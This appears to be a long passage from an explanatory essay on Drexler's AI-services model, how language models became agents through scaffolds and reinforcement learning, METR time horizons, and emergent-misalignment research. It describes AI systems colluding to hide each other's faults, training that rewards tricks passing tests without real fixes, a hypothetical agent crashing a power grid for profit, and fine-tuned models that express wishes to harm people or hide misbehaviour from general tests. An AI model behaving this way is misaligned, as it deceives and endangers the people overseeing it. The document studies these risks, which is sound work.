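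Drexler considered it unnecessary to build a single system that would hold every ability, modify itself and pursue goals in the world. Other writers thought such agents were inevitable, either because self-improving AI would almost unavoidably become one or because they would be too valuable to resist building. Drexler replied to the first argument that AI research could be automated without a system that improves itself. He replied to the second that AI services could meet the demand, since no job requires every ability and a customer with a new kind of job needs only a way to get a new service built.

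The claim is therefore narrower than it may sound from the title of section 12, "AGI agents offer no compelling value". A company could buy an agent to repair its checkout without contradicting the claim, because that agent has a bounded job and doesn't need to modify itself. It would be evidence against the claim if a company gave one system every job and the freedom to decide what to do next, and this worked much better than a set of services.

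Drexler agreed with Gwern that some decisions, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading, are too fast for people. He argued that strategic decisions are different because the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people may disagree about what counts as success. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a person can choose among them with little loss. He gave American nuclear policy as an example of a strategy that still allows quick reactions, since officials revise it over decades but it provides for an immediate counterstrike.

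Amdahl's law supports Drexler's view for decisions that are made rarely. If a manager spends one day choosing a plan that the company then follows for 90 days, removing the manager saves about 1% of the time. But many decisions, such as which of forty bugs to fix this week, are less urgent than steering a missile and less important than setting national strategy, and he gave no rule for them. His forecast that senior people will keep their authority could hold even if they handed AI nearly every decision below the top level.

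Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once remarked to Drexler that even the goal of playing the best possible chess could justify converting every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replied to Bostrom that the thesis applies to goals that concern the indefinite future, not to tasks such as translating one sentence. Bostrom also held that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and Drexler concluded from this that very high intelligence could be applied to small, finite tasks.

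Several systems might still cooperate to deceive people, each hiding the others' faults. Section 20, "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided", lists ways to make this difficult: use many systems, give them different training and information, set some to criticise others, and use copies with no memory of earlier problems. If three programs propose repairs to the checkout and four others look for faults, a bad repair gets through only if none of the critics reports it. The scheme relies on developers to put these measures in place, and it assumes that they control what each system knows and that the systems really do differ. Four copies of one model would be weaker critics than four systems with different histories.

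### What Drexler conceded

Drexler claimed in section 12 that general agents lack compelling value, but he also thought someone would likely build one "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI. Services able to build any AI system could presumably build a general agent too, making the job easier. His claim about value concerns practical usefulness, so the mere existence of a general agent would not refute it.

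Drexler expected AI to do more than give advice. "People will want AI systems that plan and act in the world", he wrote, and his comprehensive services include task-focused agents as well as the service of developing them. Karnofsky's tool, by contrast, leaves every action to a person. A factory robot or a self-driving car fits Drexler's model as long as its job has limits. Evidence that companies use agents therefore counts much more directly against tool AI than against AI services.

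In section 12.10, Drexler wrote that "no bright line" separates safe services from unsafe general agents. A company could add a planner to a bug-fixing service and then give the planner a budget, for example, without any single step turning the whole into an agent. In section 14.8, he warned that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He considered this a real concern because evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler creatures. He expected bad interactions among services to be routine and developers to learn from them, and he asked for further research on which combinations produce them.

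He also worried about goals that people would choose deliberately. In section 18.9 he imagines a reinforcement learning system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid to cause it. In section 14.8 he describes money-maximising agents as a possibility, "or likelihood", that presents particularly difficult problems. The claim about dangerous goals therefore applies only to tasks that people have bounded, and he leaves open how often people will bound them.

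### Objections in 2019

Five people published summaries or reviews of the report between January and August 2019, according to *Comprehensive AI Services*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. They included Shah, the economist Robin Hanson and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) drew on several conversations with Drexler, and Ngo revised his summary of the model after Drexler commented on drafts.

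Ngo agreed that AI services would probably be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that many complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays would share that work. Drexler had argued in the report that a unified system must perform the same subtasks anyway and only hides them from view. He also allowed components to be deeply integrated. Ngo didn't deny that advanced AI might have parts, but he argued that people couldn't specify or even understand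 them without losing to developers who let training find the structure. If people understand none of the parts, he pointed out, each lobe of a human brain could count as a service, and the combination would have all the usual dangers.

Ngo also thought that one system would be more efficient if many services needed the same abilities, especially if it could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. Drexler proposed handling new tasks with a service that trains other services, which would take time and computing. A collection of specialists makes sense if every new job requires its own training, but less so if one system can learn a job from a few instructions.

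Ngo had another reason to expect open-ended agents. Humans acquired general intelligence by interacting freely with the world, and many researchers hoped to train AI in a similar way. Drexler had already considered such training in Section 7 of his report. He argued that a system could gain broad skills through open-ended exploration and then apply them to bounded jobs, because human-like skills don't bring human-like life goals with them. He conceded that such skills bring special risks, including political manipulation.

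Even if the services model proved right at first, Ngo expected pressure to remove people from it. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, a company has no reason to keep the chief executive. It might then merge its services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. This is close to the opposite of the forecast in section 27. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. The forecast and this concern are compatible, because a few companies could surrender control even if most had little reason to. But the model's safety depends heavily on people keeping strategic authority.

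Someone or something also has to combine the services. Ngo suspected that an overseer able to assign any task would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and a long period to carry out its plans. An overseer with its own goal could use all the other services to pursue it. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, and that the two of them would then disagree about whether the divided version could compete.

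In the longer term, Ngo expected unified agents to overtake any collection of services, and he did not trust governments to coordinate well enough to stop people building them. Drexler proposed using advanced services first to prepare defences, with surveillance and security systems that would have far more resources than any hostile agent. He acknowledged that this raised political questions he had not answered. Ngo thought the model described the early steps towards AGI well, but the period that worried him most less well. He valued it more as a research programme than as a prediction.

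Other early readers asked how much confidence any single scenario deserved, given alternatives such as computer emulations of human brains. One reply was that services were more likely than any one alternative because they extended existing trends, though probably not more likely than all the alternatives together. Another reader thought developers could put a single learning algorithm, able to master any subject, inside every service without making the services more like agents, because generality and goal-directedness are separate properties. The reply was that if someone found such an algorithm early, somebody would probably use it to build a general agent, because services would not yet have captured the economic benefits.

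## How were language models turned into agents?

In 2019, critics of Drexler's model debated whether a single learning algorithm could master every kind of job. Language models later came closest to doing so, and developers turned them into agents in two stages. From 2022, they put scaffolds around models that had learned only to continue text and to chat. From late 2024, they also trained models on the results of the models' own actions, after which agents began to finish jobs that take a skilled person hours.

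### A loop around a chat model

*ReAct* (2022) introduced the pattern that most scaffolds still follow. Earlier methods had a model either reason in text or produce commands, and ReAct mixed the two. Let *A* be the set of actions that an environment permits, such as running a search, and let *L* be everything that a model can write in ordinary language. At each step the model chooses its next output from

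*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*,

which means from either set. When the output is an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. When it is language, nothing happens outside the model, but the note stays in the text that the model reads at the next step. Asked to fix the shop's double tax charge, a model might write that two parts of the program probably both add tax, search the code for "tax", read the results, and write a new guess.

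This required no training. A person wrote one or two examples of someone thinking and acting, and the model continued in the same way. The method therefore relied on a simulator's skill at continuing a familiar kind of document. The paper acknowledged that prompting gave only limited support for reasoning and acting, and it suggested more training data and reinforcement learning.

Later experiments showed how limited that support was. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested the method on tasks that included AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The gains came mainly from how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the new problem, not from mixing thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Changes as small as replacing words with synonyms disrupted the results. The method is therefore likely to help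 less with problems such as an unfamiliar software bug, for which a company has no nearly identical example.

In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a video game developer, released AutoGPT, a free program that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal and repeatedly prompted it to plan, act and criticise its own plan. Other programmers soon published similar loops, including BabyAGI, which kept a running list of subtasks. Tallinn had described this kind of "master" program to Karnofsky in 2011, and both men had correctly expected it to be easy to write. Hobbyists wrote working versions within weeks of GPT-4's release. But these agents worked poorly. Users found that AutoGPT repeated searches, forgot what it had finished and added subtasks faster than it completed them. It took several more years to build competent agents.

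### How small errors add up

If each step of an *n*-step job succeeds with probability *p* and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the job, the job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

A chat assistant that gives a good answer 99 times out of 100 seems excellent, but an agent with the same error rate per step fails most jobs of 100 steps. If *p* is the chance of getting each step right and errors are rare, the agent succeeds half the time on jobs of about 0.69 / (1 − *p*) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the longest job it can finish half the time about ten times as long.

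Agents can also repair their mistakes. If an agent errs once in 100 steps but notices and corrects nine mistakes out of ten, it does as well as one that errs once in 1,000 steps. But in practice, steps are not independent. Misreading the request at the start can spoil everything after it, while a mistyped file name takes one extra command to fix.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In the same paper, METR suggested that horizons had grown mainly because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, as well as better at reasoning and using tools. The models AutoGPT ran on had lacked those abilities, and improving the loop could not add them.

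### From predicting text to scoring results

Pretraining lowers a quantity called the loss. For a passage of *N* fragments, *x*₁ to *x*_N, the loss is

*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁ … *x*ₜ₋₁; θ).

θ is the model's billions of adjustable numbers, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to fragment *x*ₜ given the fragments before it. Σ sums the terms for all *N* fragments, and log is the natural logarithm. If the model assigns each real fragment a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39. At one half it falls to 0.69, and it reaches zero only if the model predicts every fragment with certainty. Each term compares the model's prediction with existing text, so a forum post recommending a repair that doesn't work counts as much as one recommending a repair that does.

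Reinforcement learning raises a different quantity:

*J*(θ) = E[*R*(τ)].

The symbol τ is one complete attempt, which includes everything the model wrote and everything the environment returned. *R*(τ) is the score for that attempt, and E means the average over the attempts that a model with the numbers θ would make. Human text does not appear in this formula. A common way to raise *J* is to change θ after each attempt by

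η × (*R* − *b*) × Σ ∇ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ; θ).

*a*ₜ is what the model wrote at step *t*, and *h*ₜ is its full input at that step. The expression beginning with ∇ is the direction to move the model's parameters to make *a*ₜ more likely. The baseline *b* is usually the average score of several attempts at the same problem, and η scales the size of the change. The update makes attempts that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

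Pretraining also adjusts θ to make certain text more probable, but people wrote that text and every fragment has the same weight. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text, and the weight depends on how the attempt turned out. Whether a model trained with reinforcement learning still imitates characters is a separate question.

### Problems with checkable answers

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying examination for the American mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for its earlier GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its DeepSeek-R1 model. For one version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and gave it no worked solutions to copy. A program checked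 the model's final answers to mathematics problems against the known ones, or ran tests on the model's code. DeepSeek then compared groups of attempts much as the formula describes. During training, the model wrote longer workings and revisited earlier steps more often, although DeepSeek had not scored the reasoning itself.

Developers probably began with such problems because a program can score millions of attempts cheaply. Training also requires some attempts to succeed. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average, *R* − *b* is zero, and the model learns nothing. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 50-step job about once in 200 tries, so better reasoning on short problems made it more practical to train on long ones.

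In late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its pretrained models over time, which is evidence of how much this later training mattered. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely fragments. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities, though they were released almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

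Perplexity is an imperfect measure because it depends partly on how a model divides text into fragments. OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. The figures also can't be used to separate the effects of training on actions from those of other training after pretraining, and researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out ability the model already had.

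### One training episode

To train a model to repair software, developers need an environment. For the tax bug, this would be an isolated computer holding the shop's code from before the fix. The model receives the bug report and a scaffold that lets it run commands and edit files. The developers also keep tests that the model can't access. Some fail on the faulty code, such as one that buys a single item and checks the tax. Others, such as one that processes a refund, already pass and should keep passing.

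The model writes a command that searches the code for "tax", and the scaffold returns 60 lines. The model opens two files and writes a short program that places a test order, and the output shows the double charge. It deletes the tax calculation from one file. The total for the test order is now correct, but an order with a discount code is charged no tax. The model restores the deleted line, adds a condition to it, runs both orders again and reports that the job is finished. The whole job takes perhaps 40 actions.

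The training program copies the changed files to a clean computer and runs the hidden tests. If all the tests pass, the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at this bug and two succeed. The average reward, *b*, is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. The training program then changes θ so that all 40 actions in a successful attempt become slightly more likely in similar situations. This step uses only the text the model wrote, because the command results came from the environment.

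Training also reinforces any useless actions in a successful attempt, since the reward doesn't show which of the 40 steps mattered. Over thousands of bugs, useless actions turn up in failures about as often as in successes, so the effects of training on them roughly cancel. If attempts that reproduce the fault before editing pass more often, the model becomes more likely to reproduce faults first. The same process reinforces any trick that passes the tests without repairing the software.

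Computer use fits the same scheme. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a task in OSWorld, a widely used test, as an instruction, a saved desktop state and a script that inspects the final state and returns a reward. The agent sees screenshots and responds with clicks, scrolls and keystrokes until it finishes, the environment fails or it runs out of steps. Such a task has everything a reinforcement learning episode needs, but developers have to train on different tasks for the test scores to be meaningful.

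### The products

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released the first widely available version of computer use in October 2024. It said it had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the model had learned to work out where to click by counting pixels. OpenAI then released three agents that it said were trained with reinforcement learning. The model behind Operator had learned to use graphical interfaces, the one behind deep research had trained on difficult browsing problems, and the one behind Codex on real programming tasks.

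| Date | Product | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use, as a test release for developers | Operates a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Uses websites in a browser that OpenAI hosts |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | Searches and reads for several minutes or longer, then writes a report with sources |
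| February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Code, as a preview | Reads and edits code and runs commands on a programmer's computer |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex | Works on several programming tasks at once, each on its own hosted computer |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Combines browsing, research and commands on one virtual computer |

In 2026 the companies mostly replaced the models inside such products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and by June both had newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* lists OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon among the releases of late autumn. In *AI #197* he called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, though he still used Opus 5.5 for most of his own work because he found Astra more intelligent but in many ways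 less useful. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that a model with better scores isn't always a better agent.

### Keeping a long run going

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the window holds 200,000 fragments and each command and its result take up 2,000, the window is full after 100 steps, but a repair may need several hundred. The simplest remedy is to summarize the history. When the window is nearly full, the scaffold prompts the model to condense it into a page or two, then continues with the summary in place of the original.

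Each summary risks leaving out something that matters later. If the shop's manager said at the start that the refund code must not change, and the third summary omits this, the agent may change the code with no sign that this breaks an instruction. Scaffolds therefore let agents keep notes in ordinary files, for example on what the user has forbidden, which tests still fail and which ideas did not work. The agent can reread these notes after a summary.

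Sub-agents are another way to save space in the main agent's window. The main agent writes an assignment, such as finding every place where the shop calculates tax, and the scaffold starts a second model with an empty window. The second model may read 100 files, but it returns only a paragraph. Several sub-agents can also search different parts of the code at the same time. The main agent depends on their reports and has trouble noticing errors in them because it has not seen the files.

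None of these methods changes the weights θ, so an agent permanently keeps only what it writes down as it works. Drexler's comparison with a scientist who can no longer form new memories fits these agents well, with their files as the scientist's notebook.

How long an agent keeps working is a poor measure of what it can do. Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a complete chat application, Luisa Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. At about that time, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, had a 50% time horizon of roughly two hours.

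### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. It then puts a model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on time and text. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated to get its score.

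METR fits a curve to the results. A simple way to write it is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the time that a task takes a person, *P* is the chance that the model succeeds, *k* controls how steeply success falls with length, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks and 20% of the time on 16-hour tasks.

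The 50% is an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could tell the groups apart in advance would get much more from the agent than the average suggests.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
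| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

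The first five estimates come from METR (2026), which enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January. In March METR corrected a mistake that had made recent models' values up to 20% too high. By the January estimates, the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 and about every 89 days from the start of 2024. The estimated rate depends partly on the choice of tasks, since the old set gave 109 days for the period from the start of 2024.

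In the January tests, changing the model also mattered far more than changing the scaffold, which agrees with the experience of 2023. METR ran five models on the same tasks in two scaffolds. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in the first and 6.0 in the second, o3's was 94 and 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. In the second scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 270 minutes, about 45 times GPT-4o's.

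METR distrusts values above 16 hours because it has few tasks of that length. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for 5 of those and estimated the rest. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond nearly all the data, and small changes in a few results can move the estimate a lot. For this reason Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She still concluded that she had been too cautious, because in January she had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. The figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview means that its horizon was too long for the test to measure, so we don't know how far above 16 hours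 it is.

Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is tenfold. GPT-4's time horizon was near the start of the 2-to-30-minute range, so part of the rapid growth after it was relatively easy to achieve. That doesn't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was already past that range.

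### OSWorld and its successor

The original OSWorld benchmark, from 2024, has 369 tasks on ordinary desktop computers, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Most take a person a couple of minutes, and people scored about 72%. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its first computer-use model scored 14.9% working from screenshots alone, and three months later OpenAI reported 38.1% for Operator's model. By mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition.

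XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) argue in *OSWorld 2.0* that that score overstates how well agents do office work. Their new test has 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to claim an expense through an old company portal. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, and look up employee details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email changes what it should do. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user, who is simulated, can settle, so the agent should stop and ask.

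Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which allow two different scores. If *s*ᵢ is the score on task *i*, from 0 to 1, and there are *N* tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) defines them as

partial = 100 × Σ *s*ᵢ / *N*,

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1) / *N*.

An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task has a partial score of 96% and a full-completion score of zero. Opus 4.8 did best, with a partial score of 54.8% and a full-completion score of 20.6%. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% full completion but used less than a fifth as much text as Opus 4.8. On the longest tasks, full completion fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high.

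A partial-completion score is useful if an accountant reviews each claim, because a nearly finished claim saves work, provided that the missing part is easy to find. If the agent submits claims alone, only full completion counts. Assuming that steps are independent, an agent that finishes a fifth of its 318-step jobs has a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

XLANG Lab found that the agents dropped constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They rarely failed at clicking or programming. They spent under 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. Summaries and notes should help with the forgotten constraints, but a longer context window or a larger budget does little to help an agent that doesn't check its work.

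Later scores on the same test are hard to compare with these. *RSIAgent* covers only the 82 tasks that run without an internet connection. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) covers all 108, but its agent can type commands as well as use the screen, and the model that drives the agent also plays the simulated user and judges some of the answers. Scoring scripts can also score answers wrongly. In an example from XLANG Lab, the task is to find the shortest walking route, and a script that checks only the places along the way would accept a driving route. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since June, so the June scores don't show how well the latest agents perform.

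### Work that a program cannot score

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at real research tasks inside the company. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rate also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

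These results are far below METR's. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. He is right about the overstatement. If success in OpenAI's data falls with task length as in METR's curve with *k* = 1, the 50% horizon was a little under one hour in March and about three hours in October. METR had already put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is weaker, because a threefold rise in seven months means doubling about every four to five months, close to METR's pace. He relies on the 80% horizon from June to October, which grew much more slowly. The two horizons can grow at such different rates if agents are getting better at jobs they used to fail but still don't do the easier ones reliably.

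METR warns against reading its time horizons as a measure of whole jobs. Its tasks are self-contained, and the people timed on them started without background knowledge, like new employees. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and worse again when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including computer use and self-driving. METR reports similar exponential growth in those fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

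In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the models' abilities as growing quickly and harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tests of judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The pattern fits the way developers train these models, which involves scoring thousands of attempts. A program can check within seconds whether a repaired checkout charges the right tax, but it may take researchers months to learn whether a new evaluation was worth running, which is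 too slow for this kind of training.

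## Are language models still simulators after reinforcement learning?

Developers train an agent's underlying model first to predict human text and then, through reinforcement learning, to score well on tasks. The simulator view describes the result of the first stage. When janus set out the view in 2022, reinforcement learning played a much smaller part than it does now, and the view may not fit a model that has also learned from the results of its own actions.

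### What the simulator view claimed

During pretraining, a model's output doesn't change the text it learns to predict, so no update can favour a prediction for its consequences, such as making the rest of the passage easier to predict. janus therefore saw no reason to expect pretraining to give a model preferences about the effects of what it writes.

The people a model imitates have conflicting goals. janus's prediction orthogonality thesis holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, pursuing it well or badly, up to the limit of the model's own ability. A model's skill at prediction is therefore independent of its characters' goals, and a better model imitates both experts and incompetent people more accurately.

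The essay compares a model with the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but we attribute a wrong answer to the student. janus argued that the knowledge and goals shown in a text likewise belong to the simulacrum and not to the model. janus also rejected the compromise view that the model is an actor that cares only about playing its parts. Such an actor would have reasons to steer conversations towards predictable text, improve its own predictions and resist shutdown, and janus had seen no evidence of one.

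Other researchers described language models in similar ways. Jacob Andreas described them in 2022 as models of the agents who produce text. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues treated a chatbot's conversation as role play, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined how people might use purely predictive models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites all three works, along with janus's, as earlier discussions of the ideas in its theory. janus left open how far reinforcement learning would move a model away from prediction.

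Yudkowsky objected that predicting text perfectly would require abilities that the people who wrote it lack. For example, the internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factorise it, which is far harder. This counts against the word "simulator" more than against the claim about goals, because learning to factorise numbers doesn't give a model an aim.

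janus had also argued that a predictor could surpass the examples it learned from, and cited the Decision Transformer, a system that learns to act by predicting recorded behaviour. According to the essay, it matched the best results of its kind after training on random behaviour. One reader had run that experiment on a standard set of control tasks and reported that, with only random data, the system reached 4% of the performance it reached with expert data. If a model trained only to predict stays close to the quality of its examples, a developer who wants better results has a reason to add training by score.

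### What the view implied for agents

If the shop's checkout agent ran on a purely predictive model, its goal would come from the text it was given. Depending on how that text began, the model could simulate a conscientious programmer or, just as fluently, a saboteur.

The character would also be fragile. janus observed that simulated characters can disappear when the scene changes, and that people in stories often fail to get what they want. After 200 steps of failing tests, the most likely continuation might be that the programmer gives up.

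Copies of the model working for different customers would have no common project, since each character's goal would end with its text. janus found this partly reassuring, because a model with no stake in its characters wouldn't resist when people stopped the text. A character could still do harm while it lasted. Such an agent would be unreliable, but it would be unlikely to become the long-term schemer that Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about.

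### Narrow training, broad change

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on code with security holes, written in answer to programming requests. According to Marks and colleagues, the model then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the control experiment, in which nearly the same code was presented as material for a security course and most of the broad change in behaviour disappeared.

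The simulator view can explain both results. It holds that fine-tuning makes the assistant more like the kind of character who would write the training examples. A programmer who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably hostile or indifferent to other people in general, but one who writes the same code for students may be a teacher.

Later experiments examined models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as a model processes text. A trait such as sarcasm can correspond to a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can add or remove that direction while the model runs. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes directions of this kind that control a model's character traits.

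*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that four unrelated kinds of narrow training shared a small group of directions that the model already had before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing them from the weight updates left it at 26.6%. Adding them to a model with no fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the narrow training strengthened a character the model could already produce.

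The source of that character is less clear. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with public weights. Strengthening single features, which are directions in a model's internal activations identified by a separate program, made well-behaved models misaligned up to 62% of the time. Adjusting the features in the opposite direction returned misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. Among a million web documents, the passages linked to these features included recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers written from the same content did. One explanation is that villainous answers in the assistant's place teach a model that the assistant is villainous, which a story about another character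 does not.

Other results fit the idea of a single character less well. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned the chat model Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of bad examples, including insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. They measured how harmful the resulting models' answers were, and had the models assess themselves and choose between two descriptions of AI systems. In some cases harmful behaviour and self-reported misalignment went together. In others the model gave harmful answers while identifying as an aligned AI system.

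A hypocrite would fit the second pattern, but a theory that can explain any pattern by choosing a suitable character predicts very little. *A Case for Model Persona Research* avoids this problem by defining personas loosely, as collections of tendencies that go together and need not resemble a person. This definition covers more results, but it makes knowledge of people less useful for predicting what a model will do.

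Prompts still affect how a model behaves after fine-tuning. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises work in which Dubiński and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only in certain contexts. Mixing in harmless data, adding harmless fine-tuning afterwards, or wording the training prompts to permit the behaviour kept general tests from detecting the misalignment, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the training context. The simulator view implied much the same dependence on context.

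A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model* objected that most insecure code comes from careless or hurried programmers, so if fine-tuning on it had left the model harmless elsewhere, supporters could have counted that as evidence too. A defender of the theory replied that the examples insert security holes for no apparent reason, and that a harmless result would not have supported the theory. The objector answered that programmers write such code every day. Another reader estimated that about a sixth of the examples give every user full access to a file, which people often do out of laziness.

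The objection is fair for insecure code. It works less well for another experiment, in which researchers trained a model to use outdated bird names and the model then answered as if it were the 19th century, putting the number of US states at 38. Even the objector found it a stretch to attribute this to modern people who like old bird names.

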